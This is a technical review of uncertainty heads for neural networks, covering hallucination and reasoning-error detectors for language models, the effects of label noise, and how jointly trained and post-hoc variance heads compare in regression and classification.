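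For every token, the uncertainty head collects the weights that each attention head in the language model places on the few tokens just before it. Mistral 7B, one of the models used, has 1,024 attention heads, and looking back two tokens worked best, so each token has 2,048 weights. The uncertainty head also takes the logarithms of the highest token probabilities and compresses everything into a shorter vector. It then marks the tokens that belong to the claim, and a transformer with one or two layers combines information from across the text. The head averages the vectors of the claim's tokens, and a small classifier turns the average into a score.

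The language model stays frozen. Shelmanov and colleagues found that the head adds about 5% to the computing time, not counting the separate step of splitting the text into claims.

The training data came from 3,300 short biographies that Mistral wrote about fairly well-known people. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, split these into 68,241 claims and labelled each one supported, unsupported or too general to judge. This cost about $100 per language model.

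They then tested the head on biographies of other people and on seven subjects that were not in its training data. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, with false claims as the target. Random guessing scores about the share of claims that are false, so the baseline differs by row. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which uses the token probabilities and a small second model, was the strongest overall of the methods that need no training on labelled claims.

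| Subject | Random | CCP | SAPLMA | Shelmanov's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (training subject) | 0.291 | 0.496 | 0.536 | 0.660 |
| Cities | 0.205 | 0.368 | 0.435 | 0.487 |
| Movies | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.466 |
| Inventions | 0.163 | 0.380 | 0.350 | 0.485 |
| Books | 0.110 | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.395 |
| Artworks | 0.264 | 0.382 | 0.534 | 0.561 |
| Landmarks | 0.117 | 0.196 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
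| Events | 0.113 | 0.171 | 0.235 | 0.369 |

The head's score fell from 0.660 on biographies to 0.340 on landmarks, mostly because guessing also scores lower on landmarks. Both scores are between two and three times what guessing would give. The head beat CCP on every subject. Results on Llama 3.1 were similar, although other trained detectors scored slightly higher on inventions and events.

In all eight subjects, though, the model writes a short encyclopedic text about something famous. When Shelmanov and colleagues tested the head on question answering, its advantage shrank. On school science questions it scored 0.359, against 0.314 for the best untrained method. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 0.420 against 0.408. On medical questions it scored 0.555, slightly below the 0.561 of a plain probability score.

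### A head that reads the whole answer

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces a head called Gnosis that gives one score to a complete answer, which may be a mathematical solution thousands of tokens long. This is difficult because the amount of internal data grows with the length of the answer. Each attention head produces an attention map, a table with one row and one column per token, so each map for a 12,000-token text has 144 million entries.

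Gnosis first compresses the language model's hidden states and attention maps to a fixed size. It takes the final-layer hidden states of all tokens in the question and answer, and averages neighbouring ones until 192 positions remain. It shrinks each attention map to a 256 by 256 grid, by default using the maps from every fifth layer. A small network then extracts patterns along the 192 positions and summarises them in one vector. A second network processes each attention map as an image, adds hand-designed measurements such as how widely the attention spreads and how much of it stays on nearby tokens, and combines the summaries across layers and attention heads. A final small network merges the two results into an estimated probability that the answer is right. The whole head has about five million parameters, and the language model stays frozen.

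Ghasemabadi and Niu trained one head per language model on roughly 14,000 competition mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. They labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, so they needed no judge model or human annotator. For the largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training the head took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost $25.

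They compared Gnosis with several alternatives. One was the entropy of the output probabilities. Another was a simple probe on the hidden state of the final answer token. A third was a Skywork reward model, a separate language model with eight billion parameters whose training taught it to score answers. These are the AUROCs for answers by Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the study:

| Questions | Entropy | Final-token probe | Skywork reward model | Gnosis |
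|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Gnosis's training data did not include MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic fields. On MMLU-Pro, the final-token probe did worse than plain entropy, while Gnosis kept a seven-point lead. So a trained head isn't always better than a score that needs no training on new kinds of questions.

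Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude from the gap between Gnosis and the probe that correctness shows up across the whole answer, not just at the last token. But in their ablations, a simple network given the average of all the hidden states reached an AUROC of only 0.82, lower than the probe's 0.86 on the mathematics questions. The extra tokens seem to help only if the head can pick out patterns among them.

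The Gnosis paper also reports scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge of the answers. Gemini ranked the answers better than Gnosis in at least three cases, although the paper claims that Gnosis consistently outperforms large judges. Gemini scored 0.90 against 0.87 on Qwen3-1.7B's trivia answers. On gpt-oss-20B's answers, it scored 0.92 against 0.85 in mathematics and 0.78 against 0.75 on MMLU-Pro. Gnosis did clearly better elsewhere, for example scoring 0.86 against 0.75 on the trivia answers of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model. A judge can use knowledge that the main network lacks, so I expect a newer one to win more of these comparisons.

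The head runs much faster than the Skywork model. It scored an answer in about 25 milliseconds whether the limit on the answer's length was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens, while the Skywork model took 930 milliseconds at the lower limit and 2,465 at the higher one. However, the head needs the attention maps, and the fast attention software in common use avoids writing them out in full. A practical system would have to produce them, and the computation this requires grows with length.

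A bigger worry is that Gnosis may partly be measuring length. Long solutions are wrong more often, and the fixed-size maps don't remove all information about length. Attention to nearby tokens forms a band along the diagonal of the map, and that band gets narrower when a longer text is squeezed into the same grid. Ghasemabadi and Niu do not report how well length alone would have predicted correctness, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.95 on mathematics comes from length. Length is less likely to explain the results on trivia, where the answers are short.

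### Does the signal belong to one model?

If a head detects something like uncertainty specific to its own model, it should work much less well on answers by a different model. Ghasemabadi and Niu tested this by using the head they had trained on Qwen3-1.7B to score answers by larger Qwen3 models, without further training.

The head borrowed from a smaller model did almost as well as heads trained on the larger models. On the four-billion-parameter "thinking" model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, the borrowed head had an AUROC of 0.93 in mathematics, compared with 0.96 for the head trained on that model. The scores were 0.86 and 0.89 on trivia, and 0.81 and 0.82 on MMLU-Pro. On the eight-billion-parameter model, they were 0.84 and 0.86 on trivia, and both heads scored 0.83 on MMLU-Pro.

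Ghasemabadi and Niu take this to mean that hallucination has a similar structure in models of different sizes. But the paper doesn't specify which model's activations the borrowed head used. The head may have used the larger model's activations directly, or the small model may have processed the larger model's text and passed its own activations to the head. The second seems more likely, because the larger models' hidden states are longer vectors and the head's first layer expects a fixed length. In that case, the small model and its head judged the larger model's answers from the text alone, without using the larger model's internal states.

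Under either interpretation, most of the signal does not seem to be specific to the model that wrote the answer. Transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style, and less well from "thinking" models to ones that answer directly. This pattern is also consistent with the head responding to features of the text, such as hesitation, repeated attempts or the difficulty of the question.

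In a related experiment, Shelmanov and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2 on text that Mistral had written and trained a head on Gemma's activations, using the labels for Mistral's claims. On Gemma's own text, this head scored 0.435, against 0.461 for a head trained on Gemma's own text and 0.307 for CCP. They call this a substantial drop and recommend new training data for every model. Still, the transferred head kept about five sixths of the other head's advantage over CCP, though its training data included none of Gemma's own mistakes.

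These results agree with the small self-prediction advantage that Kadavath and colleagues found. Part of the signal does seem to be specific to the model, but it adds a few points at most in these tests. A head that mostly detects hard questions and shaky reasoning can still be very useful, but it is weak evidence that the model has knowledge about itself.

### Scoring single steps of reasoning

A long solution can go wrong at one step and then continue fluently to a wrong answer. Such errors are usually caught with a process reward model, a separate language model that scores each step of a solution. These models often have seven or eight billion parameters, so running one can take about as much compute as running the main network.

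*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) adapts Shelmanov's claim-level head to reasoning steps. It averages over the tokens of one step instead of one claim, and the design is otherwise much the same. The heads in an earlier version of the paper, called UHeads, read only attention weights and logits. The revised version adds a variant that reads hidden states from every layer. Both variants have fewer than ten million parameters and sit on a frozen language model.

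Each language model wrote three solutions to each of about 10,800 mathematics problems, or roughly 32,000 solutions per model. A judge model then marked every step as right or wrong. In one version, the judge was DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. In the other, which the researchers call self-supervised, the language model judged its own steps. That name is a little misleading, because the judge saw the reference answer in both versions.

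The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B, again as areas under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong steps. The heads in the table were trained on Qwen's own judgments. "New tasks" covers planning problems and general-knowledge questions, which were not in the heads' training data.

| Method | Mathematics | New tasks | Average over all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
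| Best method without training (token probability) | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Best process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| ReProbe, hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

The best process reward model, trained on 860,000 solutions, stayed slightly ahead of the hidden-state head in mathematics. The head was clearly ahead on the new tasks, especially planning. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step questions, it was slightly behind the best process reward model for that dataset (0.381 against 0.390).

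The comparison slightly favors the heads, because each head was trained on the mistakes of the model it scored, while a process reward model has to score text from any language model. This doesn't matter to someone who runs a single model, since the head is the better fit. The two methods also seem to detect different mistakes. Combining a process reward model with the earlier attention-based head raised the score on the MATH dataset to 0.613, from 0.586 and 0.529 separately.

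Better detection doesn't always improve answers. The earlier version of the paper used the heads to choose among five or ten solutions to each problem. Average accuracy rose from 59.8% for a single solution to 62.8% with the better of two heads, compared with 61.5% for the best process reward models. Choosing the solution to which the model had given the highest probability, which requires no head, reached 62.7%.

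Speed is a clearer advantage. MBZUAI's *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026) reports that ReProbe ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than process reward models when the scores guided a search through possible solutions. In the same article, Shelmanov attributes the good results on new tasks to confidence being more or less universal across domains.

### Do heads memorise topics?

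The main evidence for Shelmanov's warning that hidden-state detectors memorise topics is a comparison on biographies. A head that used only hidden states scored 0.582, while one that used attention weights and token probabilities scored 0.642. Adding hidden states to the second head lowered its score to 0.589. The heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, whereas those using attention could train for ten or more.

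This is good evidence of overfitting, but the training and test texts in that comparison were all biographies, so it can't show a failure on new topics. The main results don't clearly show such a failure either. SAPLMA, which reads hidden states, was 0.124 behind the attention-based head on biographies. If it had memorised topics, the gap should have widened on new subjects, but it averaged about 0.09 across the seven new subjects, and SAPLMA was slightly ahead on landmarks. The comparison is rough, because SAPLMA is also a much simpler network and the baselines differ between subjects.

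Later results are mixed. In ReProbe, which shares several authors with the earlier work, hidden states scored 0.667 on the new tasks, against 0.618 for attention and logits. Gnosis compared a version that read only hidden states with one that read only attention. The hidden-state version did much better on trivia (0.87 against 0.78), where both had trained on similar questions, but slightly worse on MMLU-Pro (0.78 against 0.80), which was new to both. This fits Shelmanov's warning, though the difference on MMLU-Pro is only two points. I suspect the warning applies more to small training sets on a narrow subject than to hidden states as such.

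In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues found that error detectors trained on one dataset often failed on others. They argued that language models encode truthfulness in several ways, depending on the task.

The newer heads partly address this. ReProbe transferred from mathematics to planning, a clearly different task. Gnosis transferred to MMLU-Pro with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on the language model. It also stayed fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.11 or less for the four models in the main comparison, whereas P(IK) had calibration problems on new tasks. But this was a fairly easy test, because MMLU-Pro mixes reasoning and factual knowledge, and Gnosis had been trained on both. The poor results of the final-token probe on MMLU-Pro and the attention-based head on medical questions seem closer to what Orgad and colleagues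 described.

Adding subjects to the training data may not be enough to fix this. Shelmanov and colleagues retrained their head on biographies plus every other subject except the one they were testing. The score on events rose from 0.369 to 0.387, but the score on landmarks fell from 0.340 to 0.338, and the other changes were similarly small. The extra subjects contributed only about a fifth as many claims as the biographies, so a larger mixture might help more.

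Heads have transferred better between languages. A head for Gemma 2 trained on English biographies scored 0.455 on German ones, where the best untrained method scored 0.306. In Chinese the scores were 0.556 and 0.444, and in Russian 0.581 and 0.493. But a linear model that used only simple attention ratios scored 0.576 in Russian, almost the same as the head. All the tests used biographies, so they don't show whether a head works when both the language and the subject are new.

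### Errors in the labels

Gnosis learned from reference answers, but the claim-level and step-level heads learned from another model's judgments, so they predict those judgments, including the mistaken ones.

Random mistakes do limited damage to the ranking. Suppose the judge gives the wrong label to 10% of claims, regardless of what they say. For a group of claims of which a fraction $q$ are false, the share that the judge labels false is

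$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

The head's best output therefore ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1. The ranking of the claims stays the same, and rescaling the outputs can fix the calibration if correctly labelled claims are available.

Random labelling mistakes do more harm in testing, because false claims are usually a minority. Shelmanov and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by hand and found that 97% were right in English, 91% in Chinese, 89% in Russian and 83% in German. In the German sample, 19.4% of the claims were false, so labelling every claim true would have been right 80.6% of the time. If GPT-4o's mistakes were equally common among true and false claims, nearly half of the German claims it labelled false would actually be true. The German results above use labels of this kind, so I would not put much weight on their exact values. The hand-checked samples were also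 small, with about a hundred claims in every language except Russian.

Ni and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's labels matched human labels on 95% of steps in one mathematics dataset and about 90% elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test data, which could favour heads trained on its judgments. Any such advantage seems to have been small, because the hidden-state head trained on Qwen's own judgments did better on average (0.604) than the one trained on DeepSeek's (0.582).

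Shelmanov and colleagues acknowledge that a head can't help with systematic mistakes, where a language model has learned misinformation and states it confidently. If the judge model learned the same misinformation from similar text, it will label the claim as supported in both the training and test data. The head will then learn to assign the claim low uncertainty, and the test will count that as correct.

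## What happens to the main network when the head is trained with it from the start?

Training an uncertainty head together with the main network can change what the network learns. In networks that predict numbers, this can make the predictions worse. Researchers have found ways to prevent most of the damage, but a head added after the main network is trained often works about as well as one trained with it from the start. Nearly all the evidence comes from small or specialised networks. No published study seems to have pretrained a language model with an uncertainty head and compared it with a matched model without one.

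### Where the head's gradient goes

Joint training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{head}}$$

The designer chooses $\lambda$. The gradient of this sum measures how much it rises or falls with a slight change in each network weight, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the sum.

Suppose the head reads the hidden state $z$ after layer 12 of a 24-layer network. For the weights $\theta$ in layers 1 to 12, the gradient is

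$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial z} + \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{head}}}{\partial z}\right)\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

Layers 13 to 24 come after the head branches off, so the head's loss doesn't update them directly. But the hidden states they receive have been partly shaped by that loss.

The task loss and the head's loss can push a shared weight in opposite directions. Suppose the task gradient for one weight is −0.6 and the head's gradient, before it is multiplied by $\lambda$, is 2.0. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the total is −0.4, so the weight still moves in the direction that reduces the task loss, but more slowly. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the total is 0.4, and the weight moves in the direction that increases the task loss.

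A stop-gradient at $z$ removes the head's term for the shared layers, and freezing the main network removes both terms.

| Set-up | What changes the shared layers | What the head reads during training |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Task loss and head loss | Hidden states that both losses are still changing |
| Stop-gradient | Task loss only | Hidden states that the task loss is still changing |
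| Frozen main network | Nothing | Finished hidden states |

With most heads, a stop-gradient lets the main network train as it would without the head. A variance head is an exception because its output also appears in the loss for the main network's prediction.

### How a variance head can spoil the predictions

With the Gaussian loss, the gradient on the main network's prediction $\mu$ depends on the head's variance $\sigma^2$:

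$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}$$

If the prediction is too high by 1 on two examples, and the head gives the first a variance of 0.1 and the second a variance of 10, the gradients are 10 and 0.1. The second example gets one hundredth of the correction for the same error.

This makes sense if the second example really is noisy, because the network can't learn much from it. Early in training, though, a high variance may only mean that the network has not learned the pattern yet. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describe how the problem then reinforces itself. When the predicted variance matches the squared error, the size of the gradient is about one divided by the error. An error of 0.1 gives a gradient of 10 and an error of 2 gives 0.5, whereas ordinary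 squared-error training would give 0.1 and 2. The Gaussian loss therefore gives larger gradients to examples the network already predicts well, and the hard ones fall further behind.

Their demonstration uses a sine curve ranging from −0.4 to 0.4, with noise of only 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the same kind of network still fitted the curve badly after 10 million. It first learned roughly a straight line, and the predicted variance grew to cover the remaining error. It later fitted part of the curve closely, but by then the points on the rest of the curve had about a hundredth of the influence that equal weighting would have given them. The true curve minimises both losses, but training with the Gaussian loss got stuck before reaching it.

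The same paper includes a more practical case, a simulation in which a network predicts how a sliding object will move. Trained with the Gaussian loss, the network predicted easy cases very accurately but made large errors on a long tail of difficult ones, to which it assigned high variances. The difficult cases mattered most because they involved non-trivial physical interactions.

### Weakening the effect of the variance

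Seitzer and colleagues proposed a correction called β-NLL (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood, the Gaussian loss). It multiplies each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

$$L_\beta = \mathrm{sg}\bigl(\sigma^{2\beta}\bigr)\left[\frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

Here sg is a stop-gradient, which makes the factor in front act as a fixed number. The gradient on the prediction becomes $(\mu - y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. For the two examples with an error of 1, this gives:

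| β | Gradient at variance 0.1 | Gradient at variance 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Gaussian loss) | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 0.316 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stop-gradient matters because without it, setting β to 1 would turn the loss into $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\ln\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2$. The variance and the error would then appear in separate terms, so the loss would be lowest at a variance of $1/e$, about 0.37, for every input.

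In a simulation of a robot arm moving objects, the correction lowered the root mean squared error on new data from 0.00163 with the ordinary Gaussian loss to 0.00096 with β set to 0.5. A network that predicted no variance and was trained only on squared error reached 0.00103.

The correction looks less effective on 12 standard regression datasets. Training with squared error alone gave the best predictions, or statistically tied for best, on all 12. Training with β at 0.5 did so on seven, and the ordinary Gaussian loss on five. So the correction reduces the loss of accuracy from joint training but doesn't eliminate it. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with a β of 0.5, and say the right choice depends on whether the high-variance examples are truly noisy or just difficult.

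β-NLL is still in use. *Patch2Loc* (2025), which detects brain lesions with a network that learns where in the brain each piece of a scan belongs, uses it with β set to 0.5. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) objects that β is one more setting to tune for every new problem.

### Protecting the main network completely

Even with β at 1, the variance head's gradient still reaches the shared layers. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, closed that route as well. Their method amounts to minimising

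$$L = \frac{1}{2}(y-\mu)^2 - \ln \mathcal{N}\bigl(y;\ \mathrm{sg}(\mu),\ \sigma^2(\mathrm{sg}(z))\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density. The first term trains the main network on squared error. The second trains the head, and its two stop-gradients keep it from affecting either the prediction or the hidden state $z$.

If the network starts from the same weights and random seed, it gets exactly the updates it would get without the head, so adding the head cannot make its predictions worse. Stirn and colleagues call such a model "faithful". They prefer this to training a separate variance network afterwards, because a separate network would have to relearn basic features, such as edges in an image, that the main network already has. *CAAL* (2026), a study of atmospheric measurements, still uses this method and β-NLL as baselines.

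The guarantee covers only the predictions. It does not ensure that the hidden states contain what the head needs to estimate the variance.

Designers can also delay training the head. *The frame-level leakage trap* (Woo, 2026) trained a network to separate the surface colours in an image from the lighting. The uncertainty head stayed frozen for the first 55 epochs (passes through the training data) while the rest of the network learned its task. All the parts then trained together for 25 epochs, as the weight of the Gaussian loss rose gradually from near zero to one. The head also had a lower learning rate than the rest of the network so that it would not dominate.

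This schedule addresses the cause of the sine-curve failure. By the time the variance enters the loss, the network has learned most of what it can, so a large remaining error is more likely to be noise in the data. The head can still change the hidden states during the second phase, which a stop-gradient would prevent.

### Heads that predict the loss

Heads that predict other targets have their own problems with joint training. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) built a head that predicts the main network's loss on an input. They used it to choose which unlabelled images people should label next, on the theory that the network would learn most from images with a high predicted loss. The head takes hidden states from several layers as input, shrinks each to a short vector and combines the vectors into one number. It is trained together with the main network on the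 weighted sum of losses given at the start of this section.

At first they trained the head with squared error, and it failed. As the main network improves, its losses shrink, so the head mostly learned to follow the overall decline instead of the differences between images. Yoo and Kweon therefore trained the head to rank pairs. For two images $i$ and $j$, where $i$ has the higher true loss, the penalty is

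$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1 - (\hat{l}_i - \hat{l}_j)\bigr)$$

Suppose the true losses are 2.0 and 0.5 and the predicted losses are 0.9 and 0.6. The predictions are in the right order but differ by only 0.3, short of the required margin of 1, so the penalty is 0.7. If both true losses later halve, the penalty stays the same. However, the output only ranks inputs and doesn't estimate their actual loss.

*Loss Prediction* (2021) reports a related problem in a later speech-recognition system. The recogniser's loss and the head's loss had different scales, and adding them easily caused gradient explosion, where updates to the weights become so large that training breaks down. The remedy was a smoother loss for the head that limits the effect of large errors.

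Joint training can also improve the main network while the head itself contributes little. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained an image classifier together with a head that decides which images the system should answer, given a target for the share it must answer. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, got better results by ignoring the selection head and choosing images using the classifier's own softmax probabilities. They concluded that SelectiveNet and similar methods performed well because their classifiers generalised better, not because of the selection mechanism. Someone who evaluated only the whole system would credit the head with an improvement in the main network.

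### Why newer systems often block the gradient

Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) applied loss prediction to large image models in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*. They found that the head's gradient conflicted with the classifier's, and solved this by stopping the head's gradient before it reached the main network.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is a widely used network with confidence heads. One head estimates, for each building block of the protein, how well the predicted structure around it will match the real one. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), who introduced AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained this head jointly with the main network but gave its loss a weight of only 0.01, so the head probably had little influence on the rest of the network.

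*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which a stop-gradient keeps the confidence losses from changing the layers that predict the structure. The model generates a structure by removing noise over many steps but trains on one step at a time, so ordinary training never produces a finished structure whose errors the head could learn to predict. The researchers therefore added a shortened version of the full generation process to training. AlphaFold 3 differs from its predecessor in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether blocking the gradient improved either the structures or the confidence scores.

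A recent system for image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object, also keeps its calibration loss separate from the main task. In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's SAM2 model a new decoder that estimates uncertainty for each pixel. The calibration loss compares this uncertainty with the actual errors, but it trains only the networks that generate difficult practice images. The segmentation model learns from its ordinary task loss, on both normal and difficult images, and from a term that keeps the uncertainty from collapsing. The calibration loss can therefore affect the segmentation model only through the images it trains on.

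### Joint and post-hoc heads compared

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of joint and post-hoc training. They trained networks to predict properties of molecules, people's ages from photographs, Californian house prices and the release years of songs. Some networks learned a variance jointly with the prediction, by several methods including β-NLL and the faithful method. For the post-hoc version, the researchers trained a network without a variance head, froze it, and then fitted variance heads on data the network had not trained on.

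Their post-hoc design is simple. For every layer $l$ of the frozen network, a separate linear head reads the hidden state $z^l$ and outputs a variance:

$$\sigma_l^2 = \mathrm{softplus}\bigl(\mathbf{w}_l^\top z^l\bigr)$$

The softplus function keeps the result positive. The final prediction is the average of all the layers' Gaussian distributions, which share a mean but have different variances.

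The table gives some of the results. The average error measures how accurate the main network's predictions are, while the Gaussian loss on new data also depends on how well the predicted variances match the errors. Lower is better for both, and the loss can be negative.

| Target | Average error, β-NLL | Average error, post-hoc | Gaussian loss, β-NLL | Gaussian loss, faithful | Gaussian loss, post-hoc |
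|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a molecule | 5.48 | 5.64 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Polarisability of a molecule | 0.043 | 0.077 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Age | 4.87 | 4.88 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
| House price | 0.304 | 0.308 | 0.434 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| Release year | 5.94 | 5.99 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

The post-hoc heads had the lowest Gaussian loss on most of the molecular properties and on age. β-NLL had the lowest loss on house prices and polarisability, and there was almost no difference on release years. The polarisability result looks unreliable, because one bad post-hoc run may explain much of the gap. The post-hoc network's average error there had a standard error of 0.026 over three runs, while the faithful method, which should train its main network in much the same way, had an average error of 0.050.

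Overall, joint training did not produce a clearly better head, but it did little harm to the predictions. On most targets, the network trained with β-NLL even had slightly lower average errors than the network with no variance head. Seitzer and colleagues found the opposite on their 12 datasets.

Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies stopped training too soon. Those studies may have chosen the stopping point by the Gaussian loss on validation data, which can start to get worse while the predictions are still improving. When Jordahn and colleagues trained until the predictions stopped improving, they did not see the usual failures. Stopping too soon may well explain some of the earlier results, but it doesn't explain the sine curve, where the fit was still bad after 100 times as many updates as squared-error training needed.

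### Why both kinds of head need held-out data

Joint training had another problem, which Jordahn and colleagues had to correct before making the comparison. A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly. When it does, the errors the variance head learns from shrink towards zero, and so do the variances it predicts.

This is disastrous on new data. If the typical training error is 0.01, the head will learn a variance of about 0.0001. When the network then makes an error of 1 on a new example, the Gaussian loss is

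$$\frac{1}{2}\ln(0.0001) + \frac{1}{2 \times 0.0001} \approx 4995$$

With a variance of 1, it would have been 0.5.

The jointly trained heads often still ranked the examples correctly by uncertainty. Multiplying all their variances by one constant, chosen on held-out data, was enough to restore a sensible scale. The figures in the table include this rescaling. A designer who trains the head jointly therefore still has to set data aside.

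The post-hoc heads used the same held-out data to learn the whole variance function, not just its scale. On one molecular property, they beat the joint heads with only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set.

### What a stop-gradient can cost

The faithful method did worst in four of the five rows of the table, although Stirn and colleagues had reported best-in-class variance calibration for it. Jordahn and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a network predicts temperature from a weather station's altitude and the age of its sensor, and the age affects only how noisy the readings are. Squared-error training doesn't push the network to retain the age, because it doesn't help predict the average temperature. The later layers may discard it, and a head whose only input is the last layer then can't predict which stations are noisy.

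In joint training, the head's gradient would train the shared layers to keep information about the age. A stop-gradient blocks this training signal. A frozen network can't learn to keep it either, but a post-hoc head can read earlier layers, where the information may still be present. In tests by Jordahn and colleagues, a single head on an intermediate layer usually did better than one on the last layer, and combining the layers usually did best.

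The way the last layer stores information may also matter. A linear head's predicted variance can only rise steadily along one direction, so the head can't represent noise that grows in every direction away from a central point. A small nonlinear network on the last layer could match the best linear head on an intermediate layer, but only when its regularisation was well tuned, and it failed badly otherwise.

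These results weaken the case for joint training as a way to get good variance estimates, at least in this kind of regression. The post-hoc design also works where joint training is infeasible, as it was for two large chemistry models, UMA and AllScAIP, each already trained on 100 million molecules. Jordahn and colleagues added their heads to both models but could not compare them with jointly trained ones. With 10,000 held-out molecules, the heads lowered the Gaussian loss from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP, compared with assuming the same variance for every molecule.

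There is less evidence for classifiers. In *Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026) trained six output heads on one frozen image classifier. Accuracy stayed between 90.9% and 91.3%, while the expected calibration error ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Calibration error can therefore vary more than fivefold without any change to the main network. However, these heads choose the class as well as the confidence, so they are not separate uncertainty heads. Jafari and colleagues leave joint training to future work.

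### Language models

To settle this question for language models, one could pretrain three models on the same data, with the same design and budget. The first would have no uncertainty head, and the second would have one whose gradient reaches the shared layers. The third would have a head with a stop-gradient, to show whether any difference between the first two came from that gradient. One could then compare the models on ordinary text prediction, and fit new heads to all three to see whether joint training had made errors easier to detect.

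The P(IK) heads of Kadavath and colleagues don't fill this gap, because their training began with a finished language model.

*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, though it builds uncertainty into the main network instead of adding a head. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward part of each layer computes a fixed output from its input. Ruffenach's version computes a mean and a spread for each unit's internal state, then draws a random value from that distribution. As with dropout, the variation between repeated runs is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The training loss combines the usual next-token loss with terms that keep these distributions close to learned expectations and stop them from becoming inactive or unstable.

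Ruffenach trained this model and an ordinary one on about 20,000 examples of writing prompts and stories, using a fifth of them for validation. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well each model predicts text. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

| Measure | Ordinary transformer | Variational transformer |
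|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 119.0 | 105.3 |
| Next-token accuracy | 22.6% | 24.0% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.035 | 0.051 |

The variational model predicted text better but had worse calibration. In a smaller comparison with 2,000 examples, it was better on both, with a perplexity of 198 versus 255 and a calibration error of 0.044 versus 0.060. The effect on calibration was therefore inconsistent even within this one study.

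The noise added during training could by itself explain why the variational model predicts text better, even if representing uncertainty doesn't help. The ordinary model did best after three passes through the data and then got worse, a typical sign of overfitting, while the variational model was still improving after five. Randomness inside a network often reduces overfitting, as it does in dropout. A fairer test would compare the variational model with an ordinary one that had a similar amount of noise but no learned spread.

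Most of the uncertainty was also in the first of the three layers, and the distributions in the other two stayed almost exactly at their learned expectations. The most likely next token changed in about a quarter of repeated runs. This shows that the randomness affects the output, but it doesn't show that the output varies most where the model is wrong.

Both models were tiny and used frozen token vectors from an existing model, so neither was trained entirely from scratch. They were trained on so little text that the comparison mostly reflects overfitting, and we can infer very little from it about a large model that sees most of its training text only once.

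## Does learning to predict itself make a network simpler?

In self-modelling, a network learns to predict some of its own hidden activations while it learns its main task. This seems to lead small networks to simpler solutions, usually with little effect on accuracy. However, simply penalising large activations might have the same effect, and the main study of self-modelling did not test this.

An uncertainty head estimates whether the network's answer is right, which depends on facts outside the network, such as whether a handwritten digit really was a 7. A self-model instead predicts a number the network has just computed, such as the activation of one hidden unit, so a network could predict all its activations perfectly and still misread every digit.

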